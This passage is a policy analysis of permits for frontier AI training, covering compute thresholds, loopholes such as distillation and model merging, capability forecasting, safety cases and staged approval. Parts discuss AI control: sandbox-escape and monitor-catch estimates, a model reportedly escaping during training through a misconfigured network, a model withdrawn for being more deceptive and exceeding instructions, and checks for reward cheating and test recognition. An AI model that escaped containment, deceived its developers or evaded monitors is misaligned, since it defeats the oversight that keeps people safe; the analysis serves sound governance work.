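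A developer counts as "large" only if it meets both financial tests. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training but earned only $40 million would not qualify, so it could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. This exemption seems poorly suited to the risks of theft and internal use, which do not depend on a company's sales.

The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, so the company ordinarily still makes those decisions. Even a company that qualifies as large would not need a framework before its first run. It would have until 90 days after qualifying or a year after enactment, whichever came later. A 29-day run, like the earlier example with 100,000 chips, could finish two months before the framework was due.

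The verification organisations assess a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. An Under Secretary of Commerce licenses these organisations and must revoke a licence in certain circumstances, for example if models that the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned of the problem. This gives the organisations a reason to be careful, but they do not assess applications to start particular runs.

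They judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm during development or storage counts as well as harm after release. The draft also defines "imminent" catastrophic risk, a term that could serve as the basis for an emergency power to stop a model. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them, which gives developers more certainty than the adjustable threshold that Wilkins describes in the Sanders-Casar bill.

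Anthropic appears to favour a similar limit on government intervention. According to a headline that Futurism ran beside the article by Wilkins, the company is lobbying for a shutdown power that applies only when a model is "poised to kill more than 50 people". A headline is weak evidence of the proposal's contents, but the number matches the one in the FRONTIER Act. Officials could rarely use such a power to stop a run before it began, because they would need to show that a model with unknown capabilities threatened harm on that scale.

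Another bill from July 2026 would let the government switch AI systems off, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). AI companies would have to report incidents and prepare a formal response to them, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. In a statement on the issue, Representative Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public temporarily. An explicit power would give officials a clearer legal basis for such decisions.

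The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would add transparency duties and third-party audits. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. A state that wanted to require training permits would probably have to wait until that period ended.

### Permission to train and permission to release

| Proposal | Permission to train? | Permission to release? |
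|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (model law, 2024) | Yes, under a permit system for advanced AI | Yes, under the same system |
| Responsible AI Act (model law, 2025) | Uncertain; permits rest on private audits | Probably, on the same basis |
| ControlAI's licences | Yes, a training licence | An application licence for new uses |
| S. 5616 (2024) | No | No, but officials could prohibit release after a review |
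| S. 2938 (2025) | No | No official approval, but the developer must take part in federal testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Probably, once the pause ends; it may be a licence for the company rather than for each run | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 draft) | No | Not in the ordinary case; the developer decides under its own framework |

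## Which training would need a permit

A law requiring permits for AI training has to define what a single permit covers, because this determines how many applications developers file and how much of their work officials examine.

### Four units of approval

A hypothetical developer is subject to a permit threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In one year, it pretrains a large model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and improves it with two rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses the improved model to train a smaller one with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and in the autumn it pretrains a successor with 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

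| Unit of approval | Applications that year | Training that escapes review |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 4 | The smaller model and all experiments |
| Model family | 2, or 1 if the successor belongs to the same family | Experiments |
| Yearly compute budget | 1, for at least 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | None, but the official may not know what each run is for |
| Whole training programme | 1 every few years | None, but the official does not judge individual runs |

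Only a permit for a single run fits the strict definition of a training permit. It lets officials judge the most specific plan, but it also gives developers a reason to split their work into runs below the threshold.

Approval by family would cover the smaller model too. But it is hard to decide which models belong to a family, because developers choose their own product names and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, also make new systems by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to old ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection from a research group that tracks AI models, counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. An authority that counted every such variant separately would have many more cases.

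A yearly budget makes it pointless to split a large run into smaller ones, because together they use up just as much of the budget. However, an official who approves 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is not approving a particular plan for using it, so the developer could put it all into one model almost twice the size of the planned successor.

Approving a company's whole programme amounts to giving it a general licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute does not go that far, but it covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in a year, so nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. They accept that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, but note that courts and bank regulators can already treat related companies as one.

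### When a run begins and how long it lasts

Developers usually train a series of small pilot models before a large run, so it can be unclear whether the pilots count as part of that run. The EU's rules avoid most of this problem by treating the start of the large pretraining run as the start of the model's lifecycle. That works less well for a permit, because a developer could call the first few months of a large run a pilot, save the checkpoint and continue training from it.

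A law could instead require the permit when a model's total computation passes 10^26 FLOP. The developer in the earlier example, which needs 116 days to reach that total with 25,000 chips, could then train for 104 days and stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP if it was still waiting for an answer. A 90-day review would cause no delay if the developer applied when training began, and the official would have a partly trained model to examine. But a thief could copy the weights of a nearly finished frontier model before anyone had approved the developer's security. A stricter rule would require a permit before the start of any run that the developer plans to take past the threshold, and require all other runs to stop there.

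The rule would also have to define which computation counts toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, and whether to count work twice when a crash forces the developer to repeat it from an earlier checkpoint. The lost work adds nothing to the model's abilities, so there is little reason to count it, except that an inspector can check a cluster's total usage more easily than a list of exclusions.

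Reinforcement learning makes it more important to count a model's total training compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a month. Neither stage reaches a 10^26 threshold in that time, but the total does after four months. A law that counts cumulatively would then require a permit partway through the work, while a law that counts each run separately would never require one. The EU's AI Act uses the word "cumulative", though Caputo thinks the word would have to be stretched quite far to cover the real source of reasoning models' abilities.

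In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. They chose that figure because fine-tuning appeared to produce a statistically significant improvement in a model's performance, about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. The exemption is small, since it would let a developer exceed the threshold by at most 15%. But the 15% cutoff is a poor guide to capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports examples in which fine-tuning with little data and computation quickly and materially changed what a model could do.

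Continued training of an approved model raises the same problem over a longer period. The EU guidelines count the original developer's later work as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model, however, becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original computation, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The leniency towards the original developer does little harm in the EU, because that developer's duties continue. Under a permit law it would leave a large gap, because a company with approval for 10^26 FLOP could keep training the same model to 10^27. The obvious remedy is for each permit to state a maximum, so that exceeding it requires another decision.

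### Models made from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can keep much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computation. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, New York's RAISE Act covers models distilled from a model above its thresholds, while California's SB 53 does not mention distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos propose multiplying the student's training computation by up to ten to account for the saving, so an authority could treat a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10^26.

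Both approaches would close the gap, but they would also lead to many more applications, since far more companies can afford a small run than a large one. A permit law would at least need a minimum size for student models. It would also have to deal with developers that collect outputs from a competitor's public service and may not know how much computation the teacher model used.

Merging models is harder for a permit law to handle. A developer could train four models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, then average their weights or join them as parts of one system. The total would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but each run would be lawful and the merger would need hardly any computation, so there may be no large run to approve. The law could treat runs as one if the developer intends to combine their results, but an official would need internal documents to prove that intention.

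Pistillo and Villalobos also consider model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the computation. An expanded model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be equivalent to one trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether the developer needed a permit would depend on the correction chosen.

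### More computation at use time

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can often replace a hundredfold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. This would be very expensive for a popular chatbot, but perhaps affordable for someone who needs only a few answers to dangerous questions.

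*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many methods of inference scaling plateau, so a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more computation might be unable to use most of it. The paper still describes inference scaling as a big challenge for compute thresholds, and suggests adding a second, smaller threshold alongside 10^26.

That would bring more models under review, but a training permit still could not control how people use them. Anyone who has a model's weights can supply extra computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view in the research literature that training thresholds are useful for preliminary screening, but that the computation models use after training needs separate rules.

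### A fixed threshold after three years

Suppose the largest training run in year 0 uses just over 10^26 FLOP. The computation used in leading runs then grows fivefold each year, while better methods cut the computation needed for any given capability by two-thirds each year. Two developers train at the leading size, three are a year behind, five are two years behind and ten are three years behind. Each developer does two runs a year at its largest size.

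| Year | Leading run, FLOP | Developers covered | Covered runs | FLOP needed to match year 0's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 2 | 4 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 20 | 40 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The authority has ten times as many applications in year 3 as in year 0, but a developer no longer needs a permit to reproduce the model that originally required one. Reproducing it would cost about $5 million at the earlier price of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP.

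To cover only the leading runs, the legislature would have to raise the threshold to 1.25 × 10^28 by year 3, but to cover the same capability as in year 0, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24, which is 3,375 times smaller. A single threshold can't do both, so a legislature has to choose between supervising the newest models and supervising a fixed level of danger.

Published estimates broadly support the growth in numbers. Epoch AI's median projection assumes that training computation grows 4.6-fold each year. It gives a cumulative total of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. These totals imply about 20 new models in 2026 and an average of nearly 70 a year over the following three years. The 2030 total ranges from 61 models in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. The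 projections leave out secret and abandoned runs, for which developers would also need permits.

Stanford HAI's more recent *AI Index Report 2026* gives a somewhat lower growth rate for the computing power behind notable models, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, though this may describe the total stock of hardware better than the largest runs. At that rate, the leading run in year 3 would be 36 times the threshold, not 125. The number of covered runs in the table would stay the same if the other developers stayed the same number of years behind. But Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 18% annual growth.

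The threefold gain in efficiency is harder to check, because leading developers increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Some individual advances look faster. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite a Google DeepMind design, Griffin, that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Neither example establishes an annual rate for the industry. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, a developer could match the original model in year 3 with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

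### Compute as the trigger

The best argument for basing permits on compute is practical. A developer knows before training how much compute a run will use, and only a few companies can afford a frontier run; Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that large amounts of computing are easy to measure and detect, and that the chip supply is concentrated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, 10^26 operations, applied only to models beyond the frontier of the time. About sixteen months after the order, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold.

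The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable measure at present. Under its guidelines, a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training used. A permit law based on compute alone would require official approval for a sufficiently large weather model, so a second test is useful.

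A more serious objection is that firms will train just below the threshold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large a run they want. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could get down to a threshold of 10^26 by cutting the run by about a sixth. With efficiency improving threefold a year, two months of progress would make up the difference. That is quicker than a 90-day review, which would give developers a reason to stay below the threshold if they were planning runs of up to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A leading developer that wanted 25 times the threshold would need almost three years of progress to make up the difference, so it would apply for a permit or train abroad.

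Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training early and leave their models more error-prone. That could happen, but a company with products to sell would more likely build a smaller model or shift its effort to methods the law does not count, such as distillation or longer reasoning. The authority would also have to investigate developers that reported 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take staff time without producing decisions on permits.

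Several repairs are possible, each with its own cost:

- A cost floor, like the one in SB 1047, reduces the number of applications but does nothing about efficient models. In the example above, matching the original model costs less than $50 million after only one year.
- A capability trigger follows danger more closely. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047's draft of May 2024 covered any model likely to match what 10^26 FLOP could produce in 2024. By 2027 that might have meant a run of only 3.7 × 10^24, with many more applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules based on dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for them.
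- An agency with power to change the threshold can respond to new evidence, if it uses that power.

The EU shows how slow the last of these can be, even though the Commission can revise its threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to help local firms, while experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to contest the classification. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming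 months. Gains in efficiency are also a reason to lower the threshold, while France and Germany were pressing to raise it.

### Changes to an approved plan

Training plans change during a run. Chips fail, the developer restarts from a checkpoint, engineers remove bad data, or the developer adds another month of reinforcement learning. If all of these changes needed approval, the authority would spend most of its time on amendments. For example, if each of the 20 covered runs in year 2 of the example had six changes, the authority would make 20 original decisions and 120 decisions on changes. If only one change in six needed approval, the total would be 40. If none did, the total would stay at 20, but a developer could win approval for a modest plan and then carry out a different one.

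An approved run should need a new decision if a change removes a reason for the original approval. Examples are a move to a less secure data centre, a large increase in total computation, the cancellation of a promised safety evaluation, and new training that lets the model run code on outside systems. The developer would only need to record restarts, replacement chips and routine software adjustments. For smaller increases in computation, the developer might have to notify the authority, but could continue the run unless the authority objected.

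The developer with 25,000 chips would lose $36 million if it had to wait 30 days for a decision in the middle of a run and could not use the chips for other work. It would therefore try to avoid amendments by applying at the start for more computation than it expected to use, such as 10^27 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26. The authority could discourage this by releasing the permitted computation in stages, but each stage would need a decision, and the caseload would rise again.

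Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a different test for disclosure, which a permit law could borrow. Between regular reports, a developer would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial extra risk of severe harm, whatever the developer called that decision. This would cover a short round of reinforcement learning that a FLOP threshold would miss. But the developer would have to predict the gain before training, and would have a strong incentive to predict a small one.

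## What a regulator could judge before a model exists

An official deciding on a training permit has no model to test yet. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, says that technologies and risks that do not exist yet are inherently hard to regulate. He adds that if governments wait until researchers understand the risks well, the danger may already be too high. A permit authority would therefore have to judge the developer, its plan for the run, and a forecast of the model's capabilities.

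### Developer, plan and forecast

Facts about the developer are the easiest to check. Inspectors can try to break into its network, find out how many employees could copy a model's weights, and read its reports on past incidents. They can also check whether it kept the promises in its last application. These checks give good evidence about the risk of theft and carelessness, but a careful company can still train a dangerous model.

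The training plan covers how the developer will isolate the model from outside systems, how it will monitor the model, and when it will stop the run. Much of the equipment for isolation and monitoring exists before training, so inspectors can test it. They can enforce a stopping rule only if it names an observable event, such as "pause the run within ten minutes if the model reaches the internet." A rule like "pause if the risk becomes unacceptable" leaves the decision with the developer.

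The forecast determines how strict the other precautions should be, since a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that holds a weak model may not hold one that is expert at breaking into computers. In Avin's flowchart, the forecast also determines who needs permission. If a model's expected abilities make it low-risk, the scheme no longer applies and the developer only has to follow other laws. For a high-risk model, the developer must get permission, assess the risks, have an auditor review the assessment, and report to the regulator. Training a very high-risk model is a serious crime. An error in the forecast could therefore exempt a dangerous model from the scheme.

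### How well developers can forecast a model

To make a forecast, a developer trains several small models in the same way as the planned large one, measures their prediction errors, and extends the trend. Suppose three pilot models use 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and their errors, or losses, are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.784. These invented figures fit the formula

loss = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.8^n,

where n is the number of tenfold increases in computation since the smallest model. The 0.40 is a floor, the error that would remain however long training lasted, because text is partly unpredictable. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, n is 4 and the predicted loss is 0.646. The pilots together need only about 1% of the large run's computation. But nobody knows the true floor, and if it were zero, the same pilots would suggest a loss of about 0.613.

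*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026, is the best recent evidence on whether a small error like this matters. It reports the losses of OpenAI's models on internal company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data. The paper calls the loss log-perplexity. The last column of the table converts it into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

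| Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name | About 50% |

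Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The gap between the mathematical results and the next expected set of abilities is only about 0.06, and the disagreement of 0.033 in the pilot example is about half of that gap. A forecast can therefore be accurate to within 5% and still leave a regulator unsure which side of an important threshold the model will be on.

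Dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 95% it completes 36%. A regulator who had only seen small models fail at whole attacks would have little warning that a larger model could succeed.

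The loss also leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that scores from different companies are hard to compare, and a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Forecasts can also be too high. Caputo cites reports that the leading companies were disappointed by their largest pretraining runs of late 2024.

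How a model will behave is even harder to forecast. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. A regulator who had assumed the new model would behave at least as well as the old one would have been wrong.

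None of this is a proper test, in which developers predict specific dangerous abilities in advance and someone else scores the predictions. OpenAI's figures are its own account of its models, given after the fact. A permit authority could start building a better record by requiring a numerical forecast with each application and comparing it with the finished model. If a developer's forecasts were often wrong, the authority could demand stronger containment for that developer's next run.

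### A safety case for training

Since the forecast is weak, an application would have to rest mostly on the precautions. A safety case is a way to organise the evidence about them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, and defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk.

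In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face. The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Put in order, a safety case on these lines works as follows:

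1. The developer states its claim, for example that a particular run on a particular cluster will not cause severe harm.
2. It divides the claim into parts. OpenAI's are alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring.
3. It attaches evidence to each part.
4. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
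5. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
6. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
7. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

Under a permit law, the authority would also have a veto. This would be a substantial change, because everyone who now has a veto at step 5 works for a company that loses money while its chips are idle.

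OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, when a pretrained model already exists and the team can experiment on it. A case for a pretraining run would have to rely on older models and on the equipment. Outside assessors would face the same problem. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four groups assess its safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An assessor could answer very little of this about a new model before it is trained.

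### Evidence for each part

For alignment training, a regulator could examine the tasks and the graders, which are the programs that score the model's attempts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes manual and automated checks for tasks that reward cheating, and graders that penalise cheating. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate reached a set level. Graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide its intentions there. A regulator can check all of these arrangements beforehand, but they are evidence of what training rewards, which may differ from what the model learns.

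Containment is easier to test. The developer can let its strongest existing models attack the sandbox, the machines that run it, and every service the new model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. The developer can also record the new model's actions in storage that nobody can alter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and says frontier training should have no live internet access. Testing matters because a network can seem sealed in its design and still leak, as OpenAI found in September when a model in training got out through a misconfigured internet address system.

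For monitoring, the most important figures are the share of bad actions that the monitors catch and the time it takes to stop the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop further model output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An hour is a long time for a model that can copy files in seconds, so the automatic pause for unanswered alerts may matter more than the speed of the stop command.

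A regulator could combine such figures into an estimate. Suppose a run includes a million sessions in which the model uses tools, and it tries to escape in one session out of 10,000. That makes 100 attempts. If the sandbox stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts and the monitors halt nine out of ten escapes in time, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is about

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/100.

If one uncontrolled escape in ten leads to a catastrophe, the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one.

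Each number needs its own evidence. To be 95% confident that the sandbox stops at least 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the developer would need roughly 3,000 independent test attacks without a single success. Even then, the new model might try an attack that no older model tried. Multiplying the numbers is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may be better than average at evading the monitors.

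### What each standard of proof would decide

Suppose a developer submits this estimate of 1 in 1,000. The developer adds that the risk is only 1 in 100,000 if the model tries to escape just once in the whole run, but about 1 in 100 if the sandbox has an undiscovered flaw and stops only 99% of attempts. The regulator's decision on the permit would depend heavily on the wording of the law.

| Standard | Likely decision | Reason |
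|---|---|---|
| "Proven safe" | Refuse | Nobody can prove that the risk is zero |
| "Reasonably exclude" | Refuse | A plausible flaw would raise the risk to 1 in 100 |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Ask for more evidence | The estimate may be acceptable, but the support for it is thin |
| "No unreasonable risk" | Depends on the harm and the cost of reducing it | The regulator has to weigh the risk |
| Foreseeable, near-term risk, which the government must show in court | Allow | The government probably can't show it before the run |

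To pass the even stricter test in SB 1047's first draft, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability rather than a catastrophe. A developer that expected its model to be good at hacking would fail, however good its sandbox was.

Under "reasonable assurance", uncertainty counts against the developer, which makes mathematical sense because even a small chance of a much higher risk raises the average. Leaving the optimistic case aside, if there is a 10% chance that the sandbox is flawed, the average risk is 0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or about 1 in 530. Further attacks on the sandbox might reduce the estimated chance of a flaw to 2%, and the average risk to about 1 in 850. A regulator might reasonably approve the run at that point, even though the developer's central estimate had not changed.

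"No unreasonable risk" requires a regulator to compare the cost of more safety work with the harm it would prevent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that another six weeks of work would halve the 1 in 1,000 risk and cost $50 million in idle chips. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, the work prevents 0.025 deaths on average, at $2 billion per death, and the regulator would probably let the run start. If it would kill a million people, the work prevents 500 deaths on average, at $100,000 each, and starting without it would be unreasonable. The regulator should also consider how often it makes this decision, because 20 runs a year at 1 in 1,000 each carry about a 2% chance per year of at least one catastrophe.

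Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than which adjective the law uses to describe the risk. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both bills put the burden on officials. Under a permit law, the developer has to provide the evidence, so missing evidence delays the run.

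Company standards are no more precise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This requirement applies during development once a system reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level. A regulator that adopted the phrase would still have to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient.

### Permission in stages

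A staged permit would rely less on the forecast, because the authority would decide again after tests at each checkpoint. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence.

OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about it. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports placing checkpoints close together. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability that emerged as quickly could go unnoticed between distant checkpoints.

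If a run of 10^26 FLOP has its first checkpoint at 10^25 and another each time compute doubles, training stops four times, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. If the checkpoints are spaced fivefold, it stops twice. If each stop takes a week, the developer with 25,000 chips loses $8.4 million per stop. Four stops cost about $34 million and lengthen the 116-day run by 24%, while two cost about $17 million and lengthen it by 12%.

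The authority could avoid these costs by letting training continue during the tests, but this is riskier early in the run. A week after the first checkpoint, the model would have used 60% more computation than the version under test, compared with only 7.5% more a week after the last checkpoint. It might therefore make sense to require training to stop during early tests and let it continue during later ones, unless a test has already found something worrying.

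Checkpoints based on compute could miss important changes during reinforcement learning, so a permit could instead require new approval when the model moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, gains access to new tools, or starts helping to build its successor. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stop at the last of these points. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Amodei also called for a power to block training or use when a model's abilities pass set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

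OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November, supports a similar rule. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, and the first test would concern how well people can monitor the model. A permit law would have to settle three questions that, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, OpenAI leaves open: where the first threshold lies, who would verify compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

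The tests may become less reliable as training continues. Pachocki expects that more capable models will be better at recognising tests, and that current methods of checking their alignment will become less effective. A good result at the fourth checkpoint might therefore be weaker evidence than the same result at the first.

### The objection from false assurance

A permit might make people feel safer than they are. Customers and the public could take it to mean that the government has found the model safe, when officials have only approved a plan and a sandbox. The developer might relax its own checks, or cite the permit in court after an accident. This risk is greatest if the authority has few experts and mostly reviews paperwork.

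Castro made a related case against requiring approval before release in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026), after officials had discussed a rule that models be "proven safe". He argued that requiring permission turns technical decisions into political ones, and that determined attackers would find similar abilities in models from elsewhere. He preferred funding more government testing and repairing the insecure software that attackers exploit. His worry about politics applies more strongly to training permits, because officials who rely on a forecast, without test results from a finished model, have more room to favour one company or punish another.

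His preference for testing is less convincing as an alternative to checks before training. Such a test comes too late to prevent theft or an escape during the run, whereas inspectors can check security and containment beforehand. Anthropic has already judged security work worth a delay. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted this (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

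The authority could reduce false assurance by stating exactly what it had checked. It might write in a permit that a named data centre withstood 3,000 attacks in March, and that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The law could also keep developers liable for harm even when they comply with it, as Amodei proposes.

If permits mainly certify security and containment, though, much of the evidence will be the same for every run in the same data centre. The authority could reuse the findings from its last inspection and examine only what had changed, such as a new training method or a much larger model. The first permit might take months of work, but later ones would take far less.

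## Whether a fixed delay slows growth or only postpones it

A three-month review before every large training run could have no effect on the pace of AI development, delay development by three months, or cut its growth rate by a third or more. The outcome depends mostly on how much useful work a developer can do while waiting and whether it needs the results of one run to plan the next.

The review delay, D, is how long review postpones the start of a run, not counting any review time that overlaps with the developer's own preparation. The generation interval, T, is the time from the start of one generation of models to the start of the next without review. The four cases below are simple arithmetic with round numbers, not a published forecasting model, and real developers probably fall somewhere between them.

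### Review during construction

A developer needs six months to build a cluster and applies for its permit on the day construction starts. If the review takes three months, the permit arrives before the chips are ready and D is zero. If the review takes eight months, D is two months. In general,

D = review time − remaining preparation time,

and D is zero whenever the preparation takes longer.

In this case a slow authority doesn't delay development, as long as developers can apply early. But inspectors can't attack a sandbox until it is built, and a developer may not settle its training plan until two months before the start. A three-month review would then delay the run by a month. If a developer plans a second run on an existing cluster, there is no construction for the review to overlap with. The developer could apply during the first run, but only if the plan for the second doesn't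 depend on the results of the first.

### Every run starts later

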